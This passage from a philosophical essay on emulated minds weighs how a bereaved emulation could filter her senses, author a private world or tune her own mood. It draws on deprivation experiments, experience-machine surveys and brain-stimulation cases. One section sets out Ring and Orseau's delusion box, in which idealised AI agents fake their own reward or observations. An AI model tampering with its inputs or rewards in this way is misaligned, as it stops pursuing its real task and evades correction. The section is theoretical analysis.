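Some simple precautions would help, though all of them would reduce her relief. The filter could always leave a visible gap, or switch itself off after a month unless she renewed it, and the management software could keep a list of active filters that no filter could hide. A grey patch where Tom's photograph used to hang would remind her of him almost as much as the photograph did, and so would an entry reading "Tom" on the list. She could have the software show only that some filter was running, but then she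 would know to be careful about silences without knowing which ones.

### When almost nothing comes in

The most extreme filter would block all input. The best-known research on sensory deprivation began at McGill in 1951, when the psychologist Donald Hebb got a grant from Canada's Defence Research Board. One practical concern was that people who watched an unchanging radar screen for hours often missed blips.

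Time's *Twilight of the Brain* described how Woodburn Heron paid students $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. Translucent goggles reduced their sight to a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves dulled their sense of touch. In 1954, William Bexton, Heron and Thomas Scott reported that the students did worse on several mental tests after isolation than before it. The students also described vivid imagery, trouble concentrating, and confusion about where they were and how much time had passed. A January 1957 article in Scientific American added childish emotional responses, hallucinations and changed brain waves. According to Scott, students came out believing that they were behaving normally while they were still working inefficiently. This suggests that an emulation who shut off her inputs might misjudge when to reconnect.

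Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) suspected that some of these effects came from what the volunteers had been led to expect. They recruited 20 male students and left each alone for four hours in a small room that deprived them of very little. It was well lit, with a comfortable chair, a sandwich and some optional arithmetic, and the students could hear birds and traffic outside.

Ten of the students first met an experimenter in a white coat, who asked about their medical history within sight of a tray labelled "Emergency Tray". They signed a forbidding release form, and their room had a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them they were a control group. They had no alarm and could knock on the window to get out.

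The students who had been led to expect trouble did worse on 13 of 14 measures and reported more of the typical symptoms. Some said the walls were wavering or objects on the desk were moving, and one pressed the button. This group gave the researchers an impression of "almost being tortured", while most of the controls sat quietly and did sums.

The experiment was small, only six of the 14 differences were statistically significant even at a lenient 10% level, and the experimenter knew which group each student was in. It still shows that expectation can produce mild versions of the effects without any real deprivation. But Orne and Scheibe never restricted anyone's senses, so, as they acknowledged, their results don't show that expectation explains the McGill results. They suggested that later studies keep the deprivation constant and vary what people expected of it.

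Two years later, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), a Human Resources Research Office study for the US Army, reported that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle affected many aspects of healthy people's behaviour. These volunteers were also isolated from other people, so loneliness may have caused some of the effect.

A much milder lack of input also bothers people. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 2014 that some people left alone with their thoughts chose to give themselves an electric shock. They may have preferred an unpleasant input to none, but curiosity could also explain the choice. Their senses were working normally, so the finding is better evidence about boredom than about sensory deprivation.

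Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, claimed that an emulation without any connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide". He offered no evidence for this, and he expected the same fate for early emulations with errors in details such as the hormonal control of emotion. Carboncopies' *How Could Whole Brain Emulation Affect Us?* predicts only that such isolation would be "exceedingly frustrating". The experiments give some support to Hanson's worry but don't settle it. A student in the McGill cubicle could still feel the bed under him and his own breathing, and he knew he would be let out. An emulation could lack all three, so the human studies may understate the harm. If they partly measured fear, though, they overstate the harm from deprivation itself, and an emulated person who expected harm, perhaps from reading Hanson, might fare worse after shutting off her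 inputs.

Hanson also thought that even crude fingers, eyes or ears could be enough to make an emulation's life worth living and to let her work as a novelist or a mathematician. If so, the danger lies mainly in cutting off nearly all input, and a filter that removes one man from a rich world carries little of that danger.

Hanson imagined emulations running about 260 times faster than an ordinary brain. At that speed, an emulation who shut off her inputs for one hour of outside time would experience almost 11 days of isolation. If she only wanted a break from the world, she would do better to have the computer pause her, since she would experience nothing while paused.

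### The delusion box

Ruth's filter blocks unwelcome inputs, but the same mechanism could supply welcome ones. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use such a mechanism to deceive themselves. Their agents are mathematical ideals that no real computer could run exactly. Each considers every computable world that fits its experience so far and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how well things have gone by that agent's standard.

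Between the agent and its world, Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box", a program that can change each observation on its way in. The agent writes the program. If o<sup>e</sup> is what the world sends and o is what the agent receives, then

o = d(o<sup>e</sup>),

where d is whatever function the agent has chosen. It starts out by changing nothing, just like Ruth's D when the filter is off.

One agent seeks reward, which arrives as a number between 0 and 1 in each observation. It can set the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be its probability that its world contains a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because at best it would get full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

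P > 1 / (2 − r).

The less reward an agent expects from ordinary life, the less evidence it needs that the box exists before using it. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.9 will use the box by the time it is 91% sure that the box exists, while one that expects only 0.2 will use it by the time it is 56% sure.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is defined by what it observes, and faking the right observations can take fewer steps than getting them from the real world. An agent that tries to predict its inputs programs the box to send it monotonous ones, which are easy to predict. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It can't learn which world it is in from observations it wrote itself, so the ideal version of this agent will not keep using the box.

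Ring and Orseau compared their reward-seeking agent to a human drug user, but noted that the agent falsifies only its reward and can still see and reason as before. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their view of the world, which Ring and Orseau thought was closer to the human case. Losing sight of the real world becomes dangerous when that world can change the agent's code. The predictor then needs real information to avoid being altered, but it makes mistakes if it takes that information in. Ruth would face a similar choice if her filter removed all distressing news, because some of it might concern the computer she runs on.

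The result applies only partly to a person. The three agents that deceive themselves do so because their utility depends on their inputs, whereas Ruth, like the problem-solver in Bostrom's argument about pleasure, also wants things she can't get from false inputs. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of simulated success, appeals to the same kind of wish. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes building agents whose utility depends on their model of the world instead of directly on their observations. Such an agent has a reason to keep its inputs accurate, because false ones would make the model less accurate. The approach requires an accurate model, but an agent without one already risks more immediate harm, as a person would if she mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

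People also differ from these agents in ways that make self-deception harder to control. The agents' aims stay fixed however long they use the box, but Ruth's brain learns from whatever reaches it, and a year without any trace of Tom could change what she cares about. She also has several motives at once. She wants to know how his mother is, and she wants the pain of the evening to stop. The second wish resembles the reward-seeking agent's and would never by itself give her a reason to turn the filter off. That reason would have to come from what she wants to know or from the people she wants to look after.

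### What Ruth gains and what she stops learning

Ruth's first two options both give her relief from reminders of Tom. If she avoids the rooms with his photographs, she can get through a working day and choose when to grieve. The filter gives her the same relief without the planning, and it can also block reminders that avoidance can't. If a tactless relative started telling stories about Tom, Ruth could stay at the table and filter out only the stories, whereas a living widow would have to leave the room to avoid hearing them.

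Avoidance is useful partly because it sometimes fails. Sooner or later Ruth will open the wrong door and see Tom's face. She may learn that it hurts as much as ever and she still needs to be careful, or it may hurt less than she feared and she may start using the room again. The filter prevents these accidents, so it could run for ten years after she had stopped needing it without her discovering that she was better. She could find out only by switching it off, which she will put off doing while she still expects the old pain. A filter that lifted for an hour every Sunday would give her regular evidence, though some of those hours would be painful.

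How much she loses also depends on what the filter removes. She has seen the photographs in her own house hundreds of times, so hiding them takes away some occasions for remembering Tom but very little that she needs to know. A letter from his mother may contain news, and Ruth can't tell until she reads it. Her present filter hides both. She could have it hide the photographs and let the letters through, perhaps with a warning on the envelope so that she could choose when to open them.

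## Writing one's own world and body

If Ruth wrote the world herself instead of filtering it, she could live in a house where nobody had ever hung Tom's photographs, or one where he came home every evening. She would then perceive her surroundings correctly, which avoids the filter's main fault, but everything around her would be that way because she wanted it to be. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether such a life would lack something important, mostly using an example in which the person has far less control than Ruth.

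### What she could set, and what would limit her

In a virtual world, gravity is a number in the physics engine. Ruth could halve it, lengthen the day to thirty hours or make glass unbreakable. She could put the house by the sea and give herself a body that was twenty years younger, had wings or never got hungry. She could fill the town with people and decide how they behaved. Software could supply whatever she left out, though much of her world would then reflect the tastes of whoever wrote that software.

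Egan (1994) works out the computing demands of such a world in *Permutation City*, a novel about scanned people called Copies. One Copy, Paul Durham, wakes in a flat where the software traces light backwards from his simulated retinas and computes only what he needs to see. When he turns his back on a painting, it becomes a grey rectangle of average brightness. The view from his window is a recording, the neighbours' doors have nothing behind them, and rough rules replace the chemistry of chewing. The software uses most of its computation on his body, which it models in subcellular detail.

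This is fiction, but Sandberg and Bostrom also expect a convincing world to need far less computing power than the brain in it. On that estimate, Ruth could run almost any landscape. A companion with a brain as detailed as hers would roughly double the computing power she needs, while a puppet that only had to look and talk like a person might add very little.

Someone also has to run the computer. In the novel, even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than living people. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) describes how poorer Copies end up in "slow clubs", where they run slower still. If Ruth ran at a seventeenth of normal speed, a living friend who talked for a minute would seem to her to finish in three and a half seconds, and ten years in her house would take 170 years outside. Durham doesn't know which city his computer is in, because the work went to the lowest bidder.

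Ruth's brain would limit her too, since it learned to see, balance and reach with one human body under ordinary gravity. Brains can adapt to a good deal. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down, and within about a week he could get around fairly well. In a 2015 virtual-reality experiment by Andrea Stevenson Won and colleagues, people who controlled a body with three arms learned to hit more targets than people with two. But they steered the extra arm by moving the limbs they had, and Ruth would have to steer wings the same way, because her brain sends no signals meant for wings. The software would have to show her infrared as a colour she already knew. Seeing it as a new colour would take new parts in her brain, which would change her composition.

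### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. A customer picks two years of experiences from a large library, then floats in a tank with electrodes on his brain. He believes that he is writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know he is in the tank. After the two years, he comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. Everyone else can plug in as well, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

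Nozick expected readers to refuse. His target was the view that nothing matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. The best-known version is hedonism about well-being, which holds that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* present the argument as an inference to the best explanation, roughly as follows:

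1. A life in the machine would feel much better than a life in reality. (Nozick simply stipulates this.)
2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their duties to others, would still choose reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. So how a life feels is not all that makes it good for the person living it.

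Nozick gave several reasons why people would refuse to enter the machine. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind, just an "indeterminate blob". The machine also confines us to a reality that people have made. In 1989 he added that we want to choose freely, and that a person in the machine would probably make no choices.

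Most of these reasons apply poorly to Ruth's house. She knows that she wrote it, so she has no false belief about where she is. Nobody has programmed her days in advance. If she is frightened of the sea, she can still choose whether to swim, and the water responds to what she does, so she can be brave or cowardly. Only the objection to a man-made reality applies more strongly, since she made this one herself.

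The first premise is also no longer guaranteed, because Ruth might write her world badly and be miserable in it. The second premise concerns a choice for life, or for years at a time, but Ruth can decide each morning how long to stay. Nozick did not object to limited use. He thought some time in the machine might teach people something, or give them pleasures that were quite acceptable in small doses.

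Leaving a private world would also be different for an emulation, because it would have no biological body to return to. When Ruth closes hers, she arrives in a virtual world that other people share, or looks out through a robot's cameras. She can leave only if the exit works. In Egan's novel, Durham opens the menu that should let a Copy shut itself down and finds that his original, still alive outside, has disabled it.

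Ruth could give up all these advantages by arranging to forget that Tom had died and that she had written the house. She would then be in the same position as someone in Nozick's tank.

### Testing the refusal

The second premise is about what people would choose, so researchers can test it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. About a third of those who chose reality gave reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as fear that the machine would break down.

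Some of the others may have refused just because people tend to prefer things as they are, which is called status quo bias. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now unplug. Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) changed Boris's story so that he would be equally happy either way.

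| Survey | Respondents | Alternative to the machine | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's scenario | 79 students | Their present life | 16% |
| De Brigard, reversed | 24 students | Life in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, reversed | 24 students | Life as a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris | 77 students | A real life with much less enjoyment | 55% |
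| Rowland, Boris | 81 people recruited online | An equally happy real life | 10% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality once De Brigard had reversed the question. That figure comes from the version in which the real life was in prison, which few people would choose. When the real life was pleasant, half chose it. That is still well below 84%, which is some evidence of status quo bias, but the two figures come from different groups of students who read different stories, and De Brigard's groups were very small.

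Weijers's own surveys are a better guide to the size of the bias, because he changed one thing at a time. His earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, claimed that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. His later figures support a weaker claim. In a 2011 survey, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, against 45 of 93 (48%) for a stranger who had not, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. A repeat in 2012 found no significant difference (p = 0.457). Most of the rise from 16% to 55% therefore came from his other changes, cleaning up the wording and asking about somebody else.

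Pleasure seems to matter more than the status quo. Seven of the eight people who chose the machine in Rowland's survey had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is a flaw, although only one of the other 73 people gave an explanation that suggested this answer. Rowland concludes that many people value both reality and pleasure and will give up reality for enough pleasure. That fits the whole table better than Nozick's expectation or bias alone.

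In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept the experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasure. The pill doesn't change perception, so the question about it concerns whether feelings should fit the facts. None of these surveys covered a world like Ruth's, whose occupant knows what it is, wrote it and can leave.

### Whether a virtual cup is a real thing

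The choice between a machine and reality assumes that the things in the machine are not real. David Chalmers denies this about virtual worlds in his 2017 paper *The Virtual and the Real* and his 2022 book *Reality+*. He argues that a virtual cup is a digital object, a structure of data that exists as surely as the computer does. It also has effects. When Ruth lifts it, the data change and make her see and feel it move. Someone used to virtual worlds sees it as a virtual cup, so they are not under an illusion.

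For Chalmers, whether a virtual version of a thing is the thing itself depends on whether being that kind of thing is only a matter of how it is organised or also of what it is made of. A virtual calculator is a calculator because it really calculates, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten.

Claus Beisbart objected in 2019 that this argument would also make the galaxies in astronomers' simulations real objects. He finds it more natural to say that the computer describes a galaxy that doesn't exist. Jesper Juul pointed out the same year that designers copy only some features of a thing. A virtual car may have doors and a top speed but no pistons or fuel, so part of it is always make-believe. The sealed doors in Durham's building, for example, look like entrances to flats that nobody has written.

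Ruth doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. The sea outside her window can calm her whether it is a digital object or a fictional sea. But she does need to know which of the things she cares about can exist in a virtual world. She can have a real conversation with a living friend who visits her virtual kitchen, and a proof she works out at the table is a real proof. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) makes a similar point about the online world Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated surroundings. A marriage, however, requires two people, and Chalmers's argument that the virtual cup is real doesn't show that a simulated spouse is a person.

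### Achievement in a world that gives way

Suppose Ruth puts a mountain behind the house and sets out to climb it. She could lower the summit, switch off the wind or appear at the top. An achievement seems to require overcoming some difficulty, and a world that its author can change at will seems to contain none.

Bernard Suits's 1978 book *The Grasshopper* suggests an answer. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but he accepts rules that make him hit it from a distance with a club, because without them he couldn't play golf. Suits imagines a utopia where machines supply whatever anyone wants, and argues that games would be all that was left to do. A man who loved carpentry could still build himself a house, but since he could have one just by asking, building it would be a game. Ruth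 could make a game of climbing her mountain by keeping the wind and forbidding herself to fly.

Ruth could cancel that rule at any moment, just as the golfer could pick up his ball and drop it in the hole. But he wouldn't win that way, because he would no longer be playing golf. Ruth wants to climb to the summit, and flying there wouldn't give her that, so the rule binds her for as long as she wants to climb it.

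Unlike Ruth, the golfer can't rewrite the rules of his game on his own in the middle of a round, though he can break them. If her feet were sore partway through the climb, Ruth could halve the mountain's height and decide that she had meant to climb the lower one all along. She would have broken no rule, and nobody would be there to object. The climb would then test her restraint as much as her strength. She could lock the mountain's height until she was back at the bottom, and while the lock held, she could no more shrink it than a physical mountain. Or she could climb with other people who would notice if it shrank.

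An author's power is also more limited than the objection implies. Ruth could fill the town with mathematicians who applauded her proof, but that wouldn't make a false theorem true. Rewriting the cello wouldn't make her a good cellist. And if software generated a coastline from random numbers, its bays could still surprise her.

A harder problem is that people value their work partly because it is needed. Suits's own hero has a vision of people who decide that life isn't worth living when they discover that they have only been playing games. If Tom's mother falls ill, Ruth's help isn't a game, because Ruth didn't choose the obstacle and the outcome matters to somebody else. A private world contains no such work unless other minds live in it.

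### Private worlds and shared ones

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, discuss Yampolskiy's proposal that very powerful AI systems make a separate simulated universe for each person. The systems' designers then wouldn't have to merge everybody's values into a single set. If Ruth wanted snow and her neighbour wanted summer, both could have their way, which they couldn't if they lived in the same street.

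Without separating them, the software could show them different weather in the same street. But if Ruth warned him about the ice, he would see none. Every such private adjustment takes away something they could have noticed, discussed or done together.

Limits set by other people don't in themselves reduce autonomy. When the neighbour refuses to have snow, he gives Ruth a reason to weigh, and she can still decide how to respond. In a private world nobody need ever refuse her anything, so she would have more power but fewer chances to find out that she was wrong.

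People in surveys also care about whom they would leave behind. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) described to 140 Americans a machine for one person, containing improved imitations of that person's favourite people, and 42% said that they should accept a permanent place in it. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could not be reached, and 68% of them said that they should accept. So part of what looked like attachment to reality was probably attachment to particular people. Nozick had noticed that being alone in the illusion was part of what made the machine distressing, though he thought that sharing the illusion would not make it real.

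Followers of Solipsist Nation, a philosophy in *Permutation City*, take the private world to its limit by turning away from the outside world and making everything they need out of their own minds. One of them, Peer, no longer cares how slowly his computer runs, and he is right that its speed makes no difference to his experience if nothing arrives from outside. Each state of an emulation depends on the state and input before it, not on how long the computer takes, so one step every thousand years would feel the same as a million steps a second. But in an ordinary universe the computer can still break down, and a person who ignores everything outside will have no warning. Farnell criticises Solipsist Nation on moral grounds, as an escape from responsibility that refuses to recognise anyone else's independent reality.

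### A simulated Tom

Because nobody scanned Tom's brain, any simulated Tom would have to be built from photographs, letters, recordings and Ruth's memories. Like the language model trained on a diary, he would be an imitation of Tom rather than an emulation.

He might be a puppet with no experiences. If Ruth knows this, he is something like an elaborate portrait, and she might find comfort in him or tell him things she never told her husband. But Nozick observed that a man who takes pleasure in his wife's love wants her actually to love him, and nobody in the house would love Ruth. Her memory of Tom would suffer too. Tom used to sulk, and if she left that out of the puppet, then after ten years of cheerful evenings she might remember and miss a husband who never sulked.

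If the simulated Tom is a mind, he is a new person whom Ruth has made to love her, and he perhaps believes he is her husband. His love would fail Mele's test of autonomy, because she installed it without reference to his judgement, when he had no earlier outlook that could support it. She would have the same power over him that an operator has over her. If she got tired of him and deleted him, she would be killing someone.

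Ziesche and Yampolskiy warn that the characters in simulated universes might be able to suffer. The occupant might hurt them on purpose or unknowingly, or they might suffer in her absence, for instance from boredom. They propose that every occupant should have an extra sense that detects measurable signs of suffering in the characters she deals with, and should stop what she is doing when the signs pass a threshold. They would also forbid her to delete characters against their will, except in self-defence.

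They admit that this policy has gaps. It wouldn't help characters who hurt one another, or who suffer for reasons that have nothing to do with the occupant. It also depends on knowing which quantities in a digital mind measure suffering, and nobody knows that yet. Even a perfect sensor would miss one kind of wrong. It would never go off if Ruth had made Tom content with everything she did to him.

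She may well be unable to tell whether he is a puppet or a person. His behaviour won't settle it, and his being software doesn't rule out his being a person, since she is software too. She could ask how he works. If his simulated brain is organised like hers, the functionalist argument that supports her consciousness also supports his. But if he is a program that predicts what Tom would have said, that argument doesn't settle whether he is conscious.

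This uncertainty makes it hard to design a good companion. A Tom who agrees with everything would take little computation and would probably be harmless to make, but he would bore her and wouldn't be much like Tom. The more he argues, sulks and wants things for himself, the more he resembles the Tom she lost. If he does this because he has a mind of his own, he has the same claim to a working exit as she has, and he might use it.

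Ruth is also making this decision while she is grieving. In the 2018 survey of the one-person machine, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept it. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so this may be a chance result. If the link is real, the people most drawn to such worlds will often be choosing at a bad time. Ruth could start with a crude puppet for an hour a week, and put off making anyone who might mind being switched off.

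## Adjusting one's own mood directly

Ruth could change how she felt in her house without changing the house. At the fourth degree of control she would alter her present state, much as a drug does, and at the fifth she would alter the affective settings that shape her later moods. Nobody has done either to an emulated person. But experimenters and doctors have been putting electrodes into the brains of rats and people since the 1950s, and some of these subjects controlled the stimulation themselves.

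### Four ways to change a feeling

A simple formula helps to separate the changes Ruth might make. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the Qualia Research Institute, describes a statistical model in which a person's mood wanders but keeps returning to a "home base". People differ in where that base lies, how far they stray from it and how fast they come back. Leaving out the random wandering, mood after t days is

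mood(t) = b + d × (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>

where b is the usual level, d is how far an event has pushed the person away from it, and h is the number of days in which half of the push wears off. Suppose that, on a scale from −10 to +10, Ruth's usual level was 2 and Tom's death pushed her down by 10 points, to −8. If h is 60 days, she will be at −3 after two months and at 0.75 after six. Real grief comes in waves and doesn't follow a smooth curve, so the numbers are only an illustration.

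Triggering pleasure adds an upward push, which wears off like any other. Shifting the usual level means raising b, which makes every day better by the same amount. Narrowing the range means events push Ruth less far (a smaller d) or the push wears off sooner (a smaller h). Because h is the same for joys and sorrows in this simple model, cutting it to six days would bring Ruth almost back to her usual level within a month of Tom's death, but it would also make her happiness after a friend's visit fade ten times faster.

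The formula does not include the fourth change, which is to what an emotion is about. Ruth's grief is about Tom, and a single number for her mood leaves that out. She might try to turn her grief into equally strong gratitude for the years they had. She might also change what an emotion is about by accident. In 1998, Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated a small area in the frontal lobe of a 16-year-old girl whom they were assessing for epilepsy surgery. She laughed and felt amused, and each time she attributed it to something different, such as a picture of a horse or the people standing around her. If Ruth raised her mood at a dinner, she might credit the man sitting next to her and become fonder of him without good reason.

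### Why there is no happiness dial

Neuromodulators are the nearest thing the brain has to mood controls, but each does many jobs. Most of the brain's dopamine comes from a few hundred thousand neurons in the midbrain, whose branches reach the areas that handle movement, habit, motivation and planning. When these neurons fire, dopamine spreads out and binds to receptors on other cells. This starts a chain of chemical reactions inside each cell that changes how easily it fires and how readily its connections strengthen. The receptors at ordinary fast synapses, by contrast, are ion channels that excite or inhibit the cell within milliseconds.

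Dopamine's effect depends on the receptor and the circuit. In the striatum, a region involved in movement and habit, one family of dopamine receptors makes cells easier to excite and another makes them harder to excite. In the frontal cortex, both too little and too much dopamine impair working memory. If Ruth doubled the dopamine throughout her emulated brain, she might become restless, form habits faster and lose track of what she was saying, and she might not feel any happier.

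Serotonin is no simpler. It comes from small clusters of cells in the brainstem, reaches almost every part of the brain and acts on at least 14 kinds of receptor, affecting sleep, appetite and pain as well as mood. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, slow its reabsorption and raise its level within hours, but patients usually take weeks to feel better. Their relief must therefore depend on slower changes that follow the rise in serotonin, and copying the effect in software would require identifying those changes.

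Human mood can't be measured with a single number either. Gómez-Emilsson cites a 2007 study by Peter Kuppens in which about 30% of people tended to feel better when they were more energetic, 30% tended to feel worse, and the other 40% showed no link between energy and mood. A setting that energised everyone would please some people and make others tense.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, found a similar split between mood and pleasure in 26 patients whose severe depression had resisted other treatment. They implanted electrodes that stimulated several neighbouring areas, including the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure involved in fear and in judging things good or bad. In the 17 patients with usable recordings, a weaker slow rhythm in this structure before treatment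 predicted more relief three months later. The rhythm's strength accounted for 55% of the variation in improvement for depression and 54% for anxiety, but it did not reliably predict changes in the ability to feel pleasure. Before surgery, the patients' depression and anxiety scores were correlated with each other, but not with their pleasure scores. After months of stimulation, depression and anxiety had clearly improved, but the gain in pleasure was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

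So a person can become much less miserable without enjoying life more, and "happier" could mean feeling less misery or more enjoyment. To adjust herself well, Ruth would have to decide which she wanted and then find the settings that control it.

Ruth's emulation might not contain those settings. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy, the main method for mapping a brain's wiring, captures very little about which receptors a synapse has, and that neuromodulators are even harder to record at scale than electrical activity. A model built from wiring alone has no dopamine level to raise and no receptors to add. Its makers could add a "dopamine" variable with the effects dopamine has in an average person, but Ruth would then be adjusting an average person's temperament rather than her own.

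### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. He measures rats' enjoyment by their facial reactions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1989, he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward systems of some rats. The animals stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when sugar water was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. In 2003, a related team found that mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice but showed no more sign of liking it. Injecting opioid drugs into certain tiny areas of the brain did increase lip-licking.

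A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what the rat feels, and Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he means brain processes that may or may not be conscious. But there is similar evidence from humans. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine. In a 2010 survey of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those taking such drugs had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating, compared with 7% of the rest. The patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, but the gap is large.

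This separation can mislead anyone choosing a setting. If Ruth tries a new one for an hour and then asks herself whether she would like to go on, she is measuring how much she wants it. A setting that raised only wanting would always pass that test, and she might keep turning it up without enjoying her days any more than before. She would do better to note how things feel during the trial and to ask a friend whether she seems to be enjoying herself.

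### Rats and patients at the switch

*On 'modified human agents'*, a history of brain research in that period, describes how James Olds and Peter Milner, working in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill, noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received a mild current in its brain, as if looking for more. In 1954, they reported giving rats a lever that delivered the current. One animal pressed it more than 700 times an hour, and nearly stopped when they switched the current off. In later experiments, some rats pressed until they were exhausted, or went without food to keep pressing. Stimulating one's own reward system in this way is called *wireheading*. Olds and Milner's work made the brain's "pleasure centres" famous, but by Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, the lever-pressing shows only that the rats wanted the current.

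The psychiatrist Robert Heath soon tried the method on people at Tulane University. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes his group's 1963 experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The man had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrode each one controlled and the strength of the current. The article treats this as a clear example of mind control, although the man pressed the lever himself.

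Heath's best-known subject was a 24-year-old gay man whom he called B-19. In 1972, Heath and Charles Moan reported using stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and they arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute in the laboratory. When B-19 controlled the switch himself, he pressed it up to 1,500 times in three hours, and he protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath wrote that B-19 felt overwhelming euphoria. Berridge has pointed out that the recorded details fit an intense urge to continue at least as well as pleasure. The historian Alan Baumeister concluded in 2000 that the Tulane programme had no scientific or clinical justification. The programme treated B-19's sexuality as a disease, and its reports are poor evidence about what he felt, since nobody else checked them.

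In a better documented case from 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and could set the strength of the current herself. The current also produced erotic sensations. Eventually she was using it all day, neglecting her washing and her family, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Several times she begged her family to keep it from her, and each time she soon demanded it back. She plainly wanted to use the stimulator and also wanted to be rid of that desire, so she is a real counterpart of Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

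A German patient behaved very differently. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a 33-year-old man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While resetting his stimulator, a doctor raised the voltage in steps. At four volts, the man rated his happiness 10 out of 10 and his anxiety zero. At five, he called the feeling fantastic but too much, and his anxiety rose sharply. They agreed on three volts. The next day he felt well but asked for a little more, to be a bit happier in the coming weeks. The doctor refused, partly because a person's mood needs to be able to rise when something good happens, and the patient accepted this.

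His request was mild, and he was not craving anything. His case shows that someone can calmly want a higher setting after his symptoms are under control. Ruth's position is closer to his than to B-19's frenzy.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator affected both his movement and his mood. With it on he could move, but he became manic, ran up debts and lost the ability to judge his own situation. With it off he thought clearly but was bedridden. Medicines did not control the mania, and no setting let him move without becoming manic. His doctors switched the stimulator off so that he was competent to decide, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

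Ruth should be careful about drawing lessons from these people. They were all ill, and relief from pain or anxiety may have driven some of the behaviour that looks like pleasure-seeking. The stimulation was also crude. An electrode affects every kind of cell near its tip, as well as fibres passing through, whereas Ruth could in principle change one type of receptor in one region. Only B-19, the man in the 1963 experiment and Portenoy's patient could control their own stimulation, and doctors had decided where the electrodes went. Doctors also publish cases because they are unusual, so these reports can't show how often people with such control would overuse it.

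Gómez-Emilsson claims that people with electrodes in their pleasure centres feel compelled to use them when they are suffering but can hold off when they already feel well. The woman with chronic pain and the calm German patient fit this pattern, but two cases are weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a newly bereaved person given direct control over their mood would find it especially hard to resist using it.

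### Stimulators that adjust themselves

An alternative is to let software control the stimulation. In ordinary deep brain stimulation, a doctor chooses a current and the implant delivers it continuously. A closed-loop implant measures a signal that rises with the patient's symptoms and sends a pulse when the signal exceeds a threshold.

Doctors had reason to look for something better than constant stimulation. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, a set of slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists the two largest trials that compared constant stimulation with sham treatment. In one trial, of 29 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. In the other, of 90 patients, the figures were 20% and 17%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

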